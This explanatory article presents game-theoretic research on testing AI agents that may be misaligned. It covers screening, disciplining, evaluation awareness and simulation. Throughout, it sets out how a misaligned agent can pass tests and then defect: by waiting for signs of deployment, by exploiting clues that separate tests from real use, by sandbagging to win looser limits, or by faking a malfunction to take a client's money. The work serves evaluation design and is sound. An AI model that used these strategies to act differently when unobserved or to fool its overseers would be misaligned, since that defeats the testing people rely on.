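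The overseer has one real task to hand over. If she deploys the agent, she gains *G* when it complies and loses 1 when it defects. If she doesn't deploy it, everyone gets 0. An aligned agent has the same payoffs as the overseer, so it always complies. A misaligned agent gains *R* by defecting in deployment and loses 1 by complying. The overseer can't see which type of agent she has, but she knows the probability that it is misaligned.

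A misaligned agent in this game would rather not be deployed than do the job properly. Chen and colleagues chose this preference as a worst case. In the coding example, it corresponds to a negative *u*, equal to −1/*R*.

The overseer chooses the number of tests, *N*, and a rule that gives the probability of deployment for each possible test record. She can't forbid an action or punish the agent, and she can recognise a defection only after it has happened.

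An agent that recognised the tests would pass them, so the overseer makes all the episodes look alike and either resets the agent's memory after each one or runs separate copies. The agent knows *N* and the rule but not which episode it is in, so it complies with the same probability *c* in every episode.

### Two effects of one uncertainty

Suppose the overseer deploys only agents that pass every test. Like the driver, a misaligned agent then does best by sometimes complying and sometimes defecting. Because any episode may be real, it sometimes defects during a test, and the overseer can screen it out. It also sometimes complies after deployment, since the episode may be a test, so the possibility of testing continues to restrain it.

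The overseer can discipline the agent only to a limited extent. Once deployed, a misaligned agent that complies with probability *c* expects to earn *R* − (*R* + 1)*c*, which is positive only if *c* is below *R*/(*R* + 1). The overseer gains from deploying a misaligned agent only if *c* is above 1/(*G* + 1). Both conditions can hold only if *R* is greater than 1/*G*.

If *R* ≤ 1/*G*, no rate of compliance is acceptable to both the overseer and a misaligned agent, so the overseer's best possible outcome is to keep every misaligned agent out. Chen and colleagues call this case "screening-is-best". If *R* > 1/*G*, she can do better by deploying misaligned agents that comply often enough, so disciplining is the better aim.

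High stakes usually favour screening. If a defection does a hundred times as much harm as compliance does good, *G* is 0.01, and a misaligned agent is worth deploying only if it complies more than 99% of the time. The agent would accept that rate only if it gained more than a hundred times as much by defecting as it lost by complying.

### A screening example

Let *R* = 1/2 and *G* = 1. A misaligned agent would have to comply more than half the time to be worth deploying, but it will never comply more than a third of the time. The overseer should screen, and she does so by demanding a perfect record. The agent's expected payoff is then

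*c*ᴺ(1/2 − 3/2 *c*),

which is largest at *c* = *N*/(3(*N* + 1)). With one test the agent complies with probability 1/6. The overseer's payoffs below assume that half of all agents are misaligned.

| Tests | Misaligned agent complies | Misaligned agent passes every test | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No test to pass | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 1 in 6 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 in 64 | 0.496 |
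| 10 | 30% | about 1 in 153,000 | 0.500 |

An overseer who could see each agent's type and deployed only the aligned ones would get 0.5. After three tests, an overseer who can't see the types gets within 1% of that.

Adding tests makes a misaligned agent comply more often, because any given episode is more likely to be a test, but it also means the agent has to pass more tests. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger in their game, so each extra test lowers the agent's chance of passing them all. That chance approaches zero as tests are added, because the agent's compliance never rises above *R*/(*R* + 1). In the coding example with *u* = 0, compliance had no such limit, and 37% of misaligned assistants still passed after any large number of tests.

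### Deploying an agent known to be misaligned

Let *G* = 3 and *R* = 2, again with half of all agents misaligned. A misaligned agent is worth deploying if it complies more than a quarter of the time, and it is willing to comply up to two thirds of the time.

An overseer who demands a perfect record wastes most of this opportunity. Her payoff is highest with two tests, at about 1.58. The misaligned agent then complies 44% of the time and passes both tests 20% of the time. With more tests, her payoff falls towards 1.5 because she turns away more of the misaligned agents she would have gained from deploying.

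Chen and colleagues propose a cut-off rule instead, under which the overseer deploys any agent that complies in at least a certain share of the tests. Over many tests, an agent's observed rate of compliance will be close to its true rate. An agent a little below the cut-off will almost certainly fail, and one a little above it will almost certainly pass. The misaligned agent does best by complying slightly more often than the cut-off requires, as long as it still gains from deployment. The overseer can therefore set the cut-off just below two thirds. As the number of tests grows, her payoff approaches

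1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × (2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 1) = 2.33.

This takes many tests. With 1,000 tests and a cut-off of 600, the misaligned agent complies about 61% of the time and reaches deployment about 84% of the time, which gives the overseer a payoff of about 2.11. The agent accepts some risk of failing by bad luck because complying more often would reduce what it gains once deployed.

An agent that defects in nearly 400 of 1,000 tests is certainly misaligned, and the overseer knows this when she deploys it. She earns more than the 1.5 she would get by identifying and rejecting every misaligned agent.

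### Whether the agent believes the rule

So far the overseer has fixed her policy in advance and kept to it. Chen and colleagues compare this with a game in which she can't commit and does whatever is best for her at each stage. To see how much depends on forgetting, they also study an agent that remembers every earlier episode but may not know whether the current one is a test. Their results give the overseer the payoffs below for *G* = 3, *R* = 2 and even odds of misalignment. The commitment figures are limits as the number of tests grows.

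| | Overseer can commit | Overseer cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent forgets earlier episodes | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Agent remembers earlier episodes | 2.33 | 1.0 |

Commitment makes little difference when screening is best. With *R* = 1/2 and *G* = 1, a misaligned agent never complies often enough to be worth deploying, so the overseer doesn't want to deploy one that has failed a test. She must also be willing to deploy an agent that has passed, which depends on how suspicious she was at the start. Three tests are enough to make deploying it worthwhile even if she begins 99% sure that it is misaligned.

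Disciplining suffers more, because the overseer would be tempted to break her rule. With *G* = 3 and *R* = 2, suppose she announces that she will reject any agent that fails a single test. The misaligned agent would respond by complying a third of the time. But at that rate she gains by deploying it even after it fails, since 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 is positive. If the agent expects her to deploy it anyway, it gains nothing by complying and will always defect.

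The only stable outcome is for the misaligned agent to comply exactly a quarter of the time, which leaves the overseer indifferent about deploying it. One test is enough to bring this about. She deploys every agent that passes and one in seven of those that fail, which makes a quarter the agent's best rate. Because she gains nothing on average from misaligned agents, her payoff is 1.5. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment she can never get more than she would from perfect screening. (They look for an extension of the CDT equilibrium to several players, because a forgetful player with an opponent may have no Nash equilibrium.)

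### An agent that remembers

An overseer who can commit does not need the agent to forget, because she can draw the number of tests at random and keep it secret. The agent then knows how many episodes it has been through, but not whether the current one is a test or real.

For screening, Chen and colleagues have the overseer draw the number of tests uniformly from zero to some maximum, then deploy the agent if it has always complied. Each position in the sequence is equally likely to be the real task. A misaligned agent defects in its first episode, because waiting would risk complying in the real task without improving its chance of defecting in it later. With a maximum of 99 tests, it does harm only if the overseer drew zero, which happens one time in a hundred. Screening takes far fewer tests if the agent is forgetful. With *R* = 1/2, four tests let through only one misaligned agent in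 200.

To discipline a misaligned agent, the overseer makes larger numbers of tests more likely than smaller ones, so that the agent does better by waiting to defect. With *R* = 2, each number of tests has to be 1.5 times as likely as the one before, or very slightly more. If there are at most two tests, the first, second and third episodes are real with probabilities of about 4/19, 6/19 and 9/19. The agent complies twice and defects in the third episode, if it gets that far. With longer sequences, the chance that the last episode is the real one falls towards a third, so the agent complies in the real task about two thirds of the time.

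In this example, a random number of tests restrains the agent with fewer tests than a cut-off does. The overseer gets a payoff of about 2.32 with at most nine tests, compared with 2.11 from 1,000 tests of a forgetful agent.

But she needs a much stronger commitment than under the cut-off rule, which at most requires her to turn away an agent she would have gained by deploying. If she has drawn the maximum number of tests, she must deploy an agent that will certainly defect if it is misaligned, even though she has learned nothing from its perfect record. If she thought misalignment more than 75% likely, she would expect to lose by deploying it. She would also be tempted to stop early, since a misaligned agent is sure to comply in its first episode.

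Chen and colleagues argue that if the overseer cannot commit, tests of an agent with a perfect memory are useless. They reason backwards from the end. An agent that remembers the maximum number of tests knows that the next episode is real, so if it is misaligned it will defect. The overseer foresees this, so she deploys at that point only if she thinks the agent is probably aligned. They say a clean test record can't reassure her, because a misaligned agent would have complied in the tests too. She learns nothing from the tests, so she either deploys on her original beliefs or never deploys. In the example, deploying gives her 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1.0.

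This argument seems to have a gap. It assumes that a misaligned agent always complies before the last episode, but the agent may not do so if the overseer might deploy it immediately. Suppose she can run at most one test. She secretly deploys the agent immediately with probability 2/5, and otherwise tests it and deploys it if it complies. If a misaligned agent defects in its first episode, it earns 2 with probability 2/5, for an average of 0.8. If it complies, it loses 1 with probability 2/5, but with probability 3/5 it passes the test and then earns 2, which also averages 0.8. Since both choices have the same expected payoff, the agent loses nothing on average by complying only a fifth of the time.

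At that rate, the overseer gets 1.4 whether she deploys at once or tests first, so she has no reason to depart from her plan either. This is an equilibrium without commitment or forgetting, and it beats the 1.0 she would otherwise get. If she can run up to two tests, a similar equilibrium gives her about 1.48. The figure of 1.0 is right if the agent knows how many tests there will be. If the overseer can keep the number secret, Chen and colleagues' claim that only forgetting makes tests useful without commitment looks too strong.

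### How much depends on the assumptions

The overseer needs to know the misaligned agent's payoffs to set the best cut-off, but a wrong estimate isn't disastrous. Suppose she asks for 60% compliance over 1,000 tests because she believes *R* = 2. If *R* is really 1, a misaligned agent loses by complying more than half the time. It will almost never reach the cut-off, so she screens it out and gets 1.5. If *R* is really 9, the agent would have accepted a cut-off near 90%, but it complies only about 63% of the time because she asks for no more.

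The overseer can require a perfect record without knowing *R*, but the number of tests she needs still depends on *R*. The coding assistant with *u* = −0.01 has *R* = 100, and 14% of such assistants passed 100 tests.

If the misaligned agent prefers complying to not being deployed at all, enough tests will make it always comply, as they did with the coding assistant when *u* = 0.01. Chen and colleagues find that the overseer needs no commitment for this. Testing works even on an agent that remembers everything, provided the number of tests has no fixed maximum. Suppose complying in the real task is worth 1 to the agent and defecting is worth 10. If each episode has a 5% chance of being the real one, defecting now is worth 0.5 on average, while complying until the real task comes is worth 1, so the agent will comply every time.

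The model also excludes punishment, which would make a misaligned agent comply more often but also make it harder to screen out. Suppose the misaligned agent with *R* = 1/2 dislikes failing a test as much as it dislikes complying in deployment, perhaps because the overseer deletes agents that fail. With three tests, it would comply 75% of the time instead of 25%, and it would pass all three 42% of the time instead of 1.6%. More misaligned agents would reach deployment, but with *G* = 1 they would now be worth deploying, and the overseer's payoff would rise from 0.496 to 0.605.

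The agent may also gain something from failing. Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned agent might be less disciplined if it expected the overseer to replace it with another agent with similar preferences. If failing were worth 1/4 to the agent in the same example, the agent would comply only an eighth of the time. The overseer would catch it more easily, but might face the same problem with its successor.

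Aligned agents in this model never make mistakes like those that led the coding company to reject most of its aligned assistants. If real ones do, the overseer can be lenient when *R* is small. With *R* = 1/2, a misaligned agent won't comply more than a third of the time, so if she requires at least 50 successes in 100 tests, it will pass less than once in a thousand attempts. An aligned agent with a 1% error rate will pass practically every time. If *R* is large, a misaligned agent may comply as often as an aligned one, in which case a lenient test won't screen it out.

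Running a test doesn't reduce the overseer's payoff in the model, so she has no reason to limit how many she runs. In the screening example, however, the second test adds about 0.04 to her payoff and the third only about 0.01. If each test also took 0.02 off her payoff, she would stop after two. Chen and colleagues mostly study what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, and they leave open which rule works best with a small number.

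The agent also has to know the rules of the game or be able to work them out. Whether it does hardly matters for screening when *R* = 1/2. An agent that expected one test would comply a sixth of the time and one that expected thousands would comply about a third of the time, but either would almost certainly fail a screen of ten tests. It matters more for disciplining, because an agent that doesn't know about the 60% cut-off has no reason to aim for it. Chen and colleagues show that screening can work even if the agent has some clues about where it is, as long as no clue ever proves that it is in deployment.

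Finding suitable tasks may be the hardest requirement. Chen and colleagues list three conditions: the overseer must be able to simulate the task convincingly, the overseer must be able to judge how well the agent did it, and the task must have real consequences only in deployment. They suggest that economically valuable work, especially work that involves long-term planning, may be harder to simulate and judge. Their example of an easily checked task, proving an important mathematical conjecture, would fail the third condition because the proof would be just as valuable if the agent wrote it during a test. They also warn that repeatedly running an AI system with an altered memory may be unethical if such systems can have interests.

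### Other economic models of the same problem

The paper seems to have remained a working paper. In 2025, Petersen's CV still listed it as one from 2024, alongside the follow-up with Kovařík and Conitzer that introduced the coding assistant. The 2024 paper attracted some notice among economists. In Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), Tyler Cowen welcomed the use of principal-agent contracts, economists' usual tool for delegation, in debates about alignment. Later models address the same problem in other ways.

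*Friend or Foe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, uses no tests. A designer must decide which patients to treat and can ask an AI for advice, but doesn't know whether it wants to help or harm. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly and loses 1 for each she treats needlessly. She knows that 40% of patients need treatment, so without further information she treats nobody and gets 0.

Suppose she lets the AI use an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI tells her so, which gains her 0.4 per patient. At worst, a misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. She can't detect the lie from her data, because two thirds of 60% is the 40% of patients she expected to need treatment. She treats everyone in the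 larger group needlessly and loses 0.6 per patient.

If the attribute instead picks out only 1% of patients, the AI can mislead her only about that 1%. It can't make it look as if most of the other 99% need treatment. Both the possible gain and the possible loss fall to 0.01. The designer never finds out which kind of AI she has, so she limits how much its advice can change. Fudenberg and Liang describe their approach as complementary to Chen and colleagues', since an overseer could both limit what an agent can influence and test it.

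In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an overseer should delegate to an agent whose values, beliefs and abilities are all uncertain. Their agent does not respond strategically to the overseer, so their analysis does not cover testing or disciplining it. They show that the overseer should trust an agent with every possible decision only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with hers. For a particular kind of task, she may reasonably accept considerable misalignment if the agent knows more or can do more than she can. People do this when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

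Herrmann and colleagues also warn that if the overseer based her tests on the decisions she makes herself, she could miss the situations that matter most. A more capable agent solves her problems better than she does, and it also meets problems she would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) presents the most general of these models. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people with private information to behave as the designer wants. In this model, the designer doesn't know the AI's goals or abilities and commits in advance to a schedule of rewards or permissions. The AI can hide an ability by underperforming (sandbagging), but it can't fake one it lacks.

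One of their examples is about how much freedom to give an agent after evaluating it. Suppose the agent spends money on the overseer's behalf, and the right amount varies from case to case between 0 and 1. The agent knows the right amount but wants to overspend by a fixed bias. The overseer can set a spending limit, which should be either 1 minus the bias or the most the agent is able to spend, whichever is lower.

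Suppose that stronger agents are better aligned. A weak agent that can spend up to 0.7 has a bias of 0.4, and a strong one that can spend up to 1 has a bias of 0.1. The ideal limits are 0.6 for the weak agent and 0.9 for the strong one. The strong agent doesn't want to pass for weak, and the weak one can't pass for strong, so the evaluation works perfectly. If the biases are swapped, the ideal limits are 0.7 for the weak agent and 0.6 for the strong one, and the strong agent will underperform to get the looser limit. If both kinds are equally common, the overseer can do no better than a limit of 0.7 for everyone, which makes the evaluation pointless. Bergemann and colleagues prove the corresponding results for a continuous range of abilities.

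In Chen and colleagues' game, the agent's abilities are known, and the tests are informative because the agent is unsure where it is. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the agent can know that it is being evaluated, and the designer learns about it from the abilities it can prove it has. The designer can also reward or forbid particular actions, both of which Chen and colleagues rule out. With these powers, the designer can use a weak AI system to set the rewards of a stronger one. In this model, a well-chosen menu of reward schedules makes the stronger system act exactly as the designer wants, even if the designer doesn't know either system's biases.

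Both models rely on the designer's commitment for their best results, and both assume that evaluation happens only before deployment. The economics blog Knowledge Problem notes that Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge their model is static, and argues for adding feedback so that the rules keep responding to what the agents do after deployment.

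## What changes when the agent has clues about whether it is being tested?

Few tests will match real work so closely that an agent has no clues about which one it is facing. A clue is any feature of a request that appears at different rates in tests and in deployment. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) counts any correlation between such a feature and being tested, however weak, as enough for evaluation awareness.

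We add a clue to a game tree by placing a chance node before each decision to draw the clue. All the agent's decision points still lie in one information set if it can't see the clue. If it can, that set splits into one set for each clue, and the agent can comply with a different probability in each. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) calls such a split a refinement, meaning that only the player's information changes, while the tree, payoffs and chance probabilities stay the same. If the overseer's rule is fixed, a clue never makes the agent's best plan worse, because the agent can ignore the clue by complying with the same probability in every set.

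Clues usually improve the agent's best plan. Suppose an agent faces one test and then one real request, and gains 1 only if it passes the test and then defects on the real request. Without clues, its best policy is to comply half the time, which succeeds with probability 25%. If it instead gets a clue that is correct 80% of the time, its best policy is to comply when the clue points to a test and defect when it points to deployment. It then passes the test with probability 80% and defects on the real request with probability 80%, so it succeeds with probability 64%.

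A clue differs from a memory, but it can give an agent some of the same information. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) cautions that recall and information can be hard to distinguish. For example, an agent that finds proof that it is deployed also learns that it passed its tests, although it remembers none of them.

### Clues that also turn up in tests

Chen and colleagues add clues to their game between an overseer and a possibly misaligned agent. The agent gains *R* by defecting in deployment and loses 1 by complying. Before each decision, it sees one of a finite number of signals. The chance of each signal may depend on whether the episode is a test, what the agent did earlier and which signals came before.

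The one condition, called full support in testing, is that there must be some number *ε* above zero such that, in every test and whatever has happened so far, each signal appears with probability greater than *ε*. A signal may be a hundred times as common in deployment as in tests, but it must have some chance of appearing in every test.

Under this condition, their Proposition 3 states that an overseer who commits to requiring a perfect record can still screen out misaligned agents as thoroughly as she likes by running enough tests, no matter how accurate the signals are.

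The proof uses the limit from the game without clues: the agent won't comply with probability above *R*/(*R* + 1) after every signal, because it would then lose by being deployed. So there is at least one signal after which it defects with probability at least 1/(*R* + 1). That signal also appears in tests, so each test exposes the agent with probability at least *ε*/(*R* + 1). Its chance of passing *N* tests is therefore at most

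(1 − *ε*/(*R* + 1))ᴺ,

which goes to zero as *N* grows.

The number of tests required can be large. With *R* = 1/2 and *ε* = 1%, the formula guarantees that at most one misaligned agent in 800 passes 1,000 tests. With *R* = 100, it takes about 30,000 tests to guarantee that fewer than 5% pass. These are worst-case limits, so fewer tests may be enough for a particular set of signals.

Chen and colleagues work out one such set, in which a signal points either to a test or to deployment. Let *R* = 1/2, and let the signal be right 90% of the time in both tests and deployment. With ten tests, the agent complies whenever the signal points to a test and defects whenever it points to deployment. It passes 35% of the time, compared with about once in 153,000 attempts without clues. With 100 tests, some signals will wrongly point to deployment, so the agent does better if it sometimes complies when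 it sees a deployment signal. It does so 17% of the time, and passes about once in 6,000 attempts.

The number of tests needed grows with the odds that a signal in a test is right. If the signal is right in 99% of tests instead of 90%, those odds rise from 9 to 99, and the overseer needs about eleven times as many tests. At 99%, an agent passes 100 tests 37% of the time and 1,000 tests about once in 4,600 attempts.

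A more accurate clue in deployment can even help the overseer. If the agent expects to recognise deployment, it has more to gain by getting there, so it may comply more often during testing. Chen and colleagues prove that this benefits an overseer who gains as much from compliance as she loses from defection, provided that *R* is above 1 and there are enough tests, but the benefit is slight. With *R* = 9 and a signal that is right in 60% of tests, raising the signal's accuracy in deployment from 60% to 90% increases a misaligned agent's chance of passing 100 tests from 0.04% to 0.4%. The overseer gains from the misaligned agents that pass, since they comply nearly 88% of the time in deployment, but hardly any do pass. With only five tests, the same improvement in the signal cuts her gain from misaligned agents by more than two thirds.

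### Signs that settle the matter

Proposition 3 does not cover signals that never appear in tests. To study them, Chen and colleagues use a "truth-or-nothing" model, which Kovařík and colleagues apply to the coding assistant. In this model, each request either reveals for certain whether it is a test or gives no clue. A test reveals this with probability *p*, and a real request does so with probability *q*.

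Two of the agent's decisions are easy. It complies when it knows it is in a test, and it defects when it knows it is deployed. That leaves the probability *c* of complying with an unmarked request. If defecting in deployment is worth 1 to the agent and complying is worth *u*, its expected payoff for each real request is

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*]ᴺ × [1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *u*)*c*].

The first factor is the chance of passing *N* tests and the second is the average value of a real request. Chen and colleagues' Lemma 10 gives the best policy as

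*c* = *N*/((*N* + 1)(1 − *u*)(1 − *q*)) − *p*/((*N* + 1)(1 − *p*)),

except that *c* is 0 if this comes out negative and 1 if it comes out above 1.

Kovařík and colleagues describe the two extremes as waiting for a green flag and waiting for a yellow one. A green flag is proof of deployment. An agent that expects to see one eventually can comply with every request that lacks one, pass every test, and defect only when it is certain that it is deployed. A yellow flag is the absence of any sign either way. If nearly all tests are recognizable as tests but real requests are never recognizable as real, a request with no sign is probably real, and the agent will get no better opportunity. It therefore defects whenever it sees no sign of a test.

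### How rare a green flag can be

The simplest case has no revealing signs in tests (*p* = 0) and an agent that gains nothing by complying in deployment (*u* = 0). Suppose the agent complies with every unmarked request, and consider whether it would gain by defecting on one of them. There are *N* tests, and in each of them a defection would cost the agent its whole deployment, in which it expects to defect safely *Mq* times out of *M* requests. There are also *M*(1 − *q*) unmarked real requests on average, and on each of these a defection would gain it 1. It does best to go on complying if

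*N* × *Mq* ≥ *M*(1 − *q*), or *q* ≥ 1/(*N* + 1).

Lemma 10 gives the same answer. With *p* = *u* = 0, its formula becomes *N*/((*N* + 1)(1 − *q*)), which equals 1 exactly when *q* = 1/(*N* + 1).

For 1,000 tests the threshold is about 0.1%. If one real request in a thousand proves to the assistant that it is deployed, it will pass all 1,000 tests and then defect about ten times in 10,000 real requests. It complies with unmarked requests because any of them may be a test, and defecting in a test would lose it the chance to defect without risk once deployed. Kovařík and colleagues present this green-flag pattern as the strategy of an AI that is confident of seeing a sign once deployed, and they explain that an unmarked request then looks more like a test. That explanation barely applies when *q* is 0.1%, because the absence of a sign is then almost no evidence of a test.

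More tests make this worse in one respect, because the threshold falls as *N* rises. The table shows an assistant for which 1% of real requests carry a sign.

| Tests | Chance of catching the assistant | Flawed programs in 10,000 requests if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 909 |
| 50 | 39% | 196 |
| 99 | 0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100 |

Up to the 99th test, each added test makes the assistant more careful with unmarked requests, so the average harm falls even though the tests catch fewer assistants. Tests beyond the 99th neither catch the assistant nor restrain it further. It is as likely to pass as an assistant that gets *u* = 0.01 for complying, because a 1% chance of defecting safely is worth exactly as much. The outcomes are very different for the company, because with enough tests the assistant with *u* = 0.01 never defects, while this one still defects when it can do so safely.

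Rare signs are even more dangerous when a single defection would be catastrophic. If one real request in a thousand carries a sign, an assistant that waits for one before defecting has a better than 99.99% chance of seeing at least one in 10,000 real requests.

None of this contradicts Proposition 3, which requires every signal to appear in tests. Proof of deployment can't appear in a test. The proposition also assumes that the agent dislikes complying in deployment. With *u* = 0, a misaligned assistant passes at least 37% of the time even without clues, so perfect screening is already impossible.

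When the agent does dislike complying, screening can still work despite some green flags. Lemma 10 implies that for an agent that gains *R* by defecting and loses 1 by complying, enough tests still screen it out if *q* is below 1/(*R* + 1). That limit is two thirds for *R* = 1/2 and about 1% for *R* = 100. Even if half of all real requests carry a green flag, an agent with *R* = 1/2 passes ten tests only about once in 150 attempts, because it would still lose too much on the other half if it complied with every unflagged request. So full support is sufficient for screening but not necessary.

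### Artificial tests and unmistakable deployment

In this model, tests that look artificial are a less serious problem than signs that appear only in deployment, because the company can make up for the first problem, but not the second, by running more tests. If 90% of the tests are recognizable as tests and real requests are never recognizable as real, the assistant complies in the recognizable tests and treats the rest as it would have treated a set of 100 tests. The other 900 tests are wasted. The figures below are again for *u* = 0, and give the chance of passing followed by the average number of flawed programs in 10,000 requests.

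| Requests that reveal their nature | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37%, then 10 | 37%, then 1 |
| 90% of tests | 37%, then 100 | 37%, then 10 |
| 99% of tests | 37%, then 999 | 37%, then 100 |
| 1% of real requests | 100%, then 100 | 100%, then 100 |
| 10% of real requests | 100%, then 1,000 | 100%, then 1,000 |

Artificial tests become disastrous only when almost none of them is convincing. If each of 1,000 tests has a 99.99% chance of revealing itself, there is usually no unmarked test at all. An assistant that defects whenever it sees no sign of a test then passes every test about 90% of the time and defects on every real request. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some artificial tests may be unavoidable, because many of the risks in question arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform.

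An overseer should therefore first look for features that appear in real requests but in no test. She can then keep those features out of deployment or add them to a few of the tests. Suppose 10% of real requests have a feature that no test has. The assistant defects only when it sees the feature, so it always passes the tests and then writes 1,000 flawed programs in deployment. If the company adds the feature to 1% of its 1,000 tests, the assistant can no longer be sure that a request with the feature is real. It then defects on only a tenth of the requests that have the feature. It passes the tests only 37% of the time, and writes about 100 flawed programs if it passes.

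If the feature is too rare in the tests, however, it might as well be absent. If it appeared in one test in 10,000, the assistant would defect every time it appeared and still pass 1,000 tests 90% of the time. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many tests are needed to encounter a rare context. If the context appears in one test in 1,000, it takes 1,000 tests on average to see it for the first time, and about 4,600 tests give a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

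Srivastava's argument applies even if the agent isn't strategic. One of his examples is a self-driving car that developers test on a few snowy roads and sell to someone who lives where it always snows. He compares a safe model with one that fails only in a context that is rare in testing, and proves a lower limit on the error of any estimate of the deployment failure rate based on randomly drawn tests. If the context makes up 10% of real requests but only one in 10,000 tests, any method that uses 1,000 tests will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

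A broader set of tests does not necessarily help either. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that wider coverage lets the overseer see more of an agent's behaviour but may not remove the information that distinguishes tests from deployment. In the truth-or-nothing model, adding varied tests changes nothing if real requests still contain something that every test lacks.

### Clues that come in batches

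Chen and colleagues state that Proposition 3 holds however strongly the signals in successive tests are correlated. But the full-support condition rules out the most extreme correlation, because it requires every signal to remain possible after any history.

Suppose the overseer has two test set-ups, A and B, which the agent can tell apart. She tosses a coin to choose one set-up for all of an agent's tests, while each real task is equally likely to resemble either. Each set-up accounts for half of all tests, so neither is evidence of deployment. An agent with *R* = 2 can still comply whenever it sees A and defect whenever it sees B. It passes half the time, however many tests there are, and then defects in half of the real tasks. Deployment is worth 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to the agent, so it benefits from this policy.

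The policy works because the clue coordinates the agent's actions across episodes without any memory. If the agent sees A in one test, it sees A in all the others, so it never has to pass a series of tests with different clues. In effect, the overseer has run one test a thousand times. She could restore full support by choosing the set-up afresh for each test, and an agent with this policy would then almost certainly fail.

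### Agents that misjudge their clues

In these models, the agent knows how often each clue appears in tests and in deployment, and responds in the best possible way. Real agents may do neither. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that a model's ability to detect tests and its tendency to change its behaviour when it detects one can vary partly independently. An agent might recognise tests easily and still behave the same in them as anywhere else.

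An overconfident agent is easier to catch. If it sees something it mistakes for proof of deployment in one test in a thousand, and defects each time, it has only a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. For the overseer, these mistakes have the same effect as a realistic imitation of deployment, because both lead the agent to defect during a test.

Some agents respond to clues without any strategy. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* separates strategic dependence on a clue from incidental dependence, in which a model has learned habits that hold in test-like conditions but fail elsewhere. The two look the same during testing. Incidental failures don't follow the formulas above, because nothing adjusts their rate to the number of tests. Their rate in deployment could therefore be higher or lower than the formulas predict.

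An agent may also wait for a sign that doesn't exist. The payoff depends only on the agent's expected value of *q*, so a one-in-ten suspicion that 1% of real requests carry a sign has the same effect as certainty that 0.1% do. With 1,000 tests, that suspicion is enough to make the agent comply with every unmarked request. If no sign ever comes, the agent does no harm, and the company sees a perfect record both in testing and in use. The agent would become dangerous if the company later changed how it used the assistant and the change supplied the sign.

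## Does being able to simulate an agent make it possible to trust it?

In game theory, simulating an agent means running a copy of it to see what it will do. An overseer tests agents to keep dangerous ones out or to restrain them, but a customer may want to simulate an agent because she would like to do business with it and doesn't yet trust it. The company offering the agent may want this too, since it could otherwise lose the sale.

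### Alice and Bobble

In their 2023 paper on simulation, Kovařík and colleagues describe Alice, who has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the AI to defect by faking a malfunction and taking the whole $150,000.

Alice can trust the AI, Bobble, or walk out. If she trusts it, Bobble earns six times as much by defecting as by cooperating. She foresees this and walks out, so both get nothing.

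Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she simulates it, she trusts it only if it cooperates. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

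If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always have the AI cooperate, and she could then save 7 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would have it defect. So both have to randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent.

Let *t* be the probability that Alice trusts blindly; otherwise, she simulates Bobble. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 in both cases. Defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, for an average of 150*t*. The two payoffs are equal at *t* = 1/6, so Alice simulates five times out of six.

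Let *d* be the probability that the AI defects. Alice earns 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* on average if she trusts the AI without simulating it, and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates it first. These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. Alice earns 16.25 on average and Bobble earns 25. In about 1.2% of all cases, the AI is set to defect and Alice skips the simulation, so the AI robs her.

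Lowering the cost of simulation makes Bobble defect less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more. If simulation cost 1, Bobble would defect 1% of the time, and Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If it cost more than 20, she would do better to walk out.

Simulation makes this equilibrium possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice expects the AI to defect more than 72% of the time, simulating it isn't worth 7 to her, so she walks out and Bobble has no reason to change the AI.

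Kovařík and colleagues' argument depends on forgetting. They assume that the AI either doesn't learn whether Alice has simulated it or can't react to this. An AI that could tell when the simulation was over could cooperate during it and then take the money, so Alice would learn nothing from a good result. The simulated run and the real one must therefore belong to the same information set, like a test and a deployment that the AI can't tell apart. The strategic player here is Bobble, which chooses the AI's policy.

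### Where simulation helps and where it harms

Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action and let the other respond. If simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. (The theorem excludes games in which the simulator has several equally good responses that matter to the other player.)

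When the players' interests are directly opposed, simulation can only help the simulator. For example, if an agent picks a number and must pay the simulator if she guesses it, the agent would want simulation to be as expensive as possible.

Simulation can also make the simulator worse off, even if it is free and optional. In the game below, the simulator chooses the row and gets the first payoff, and the agent chooses the column.

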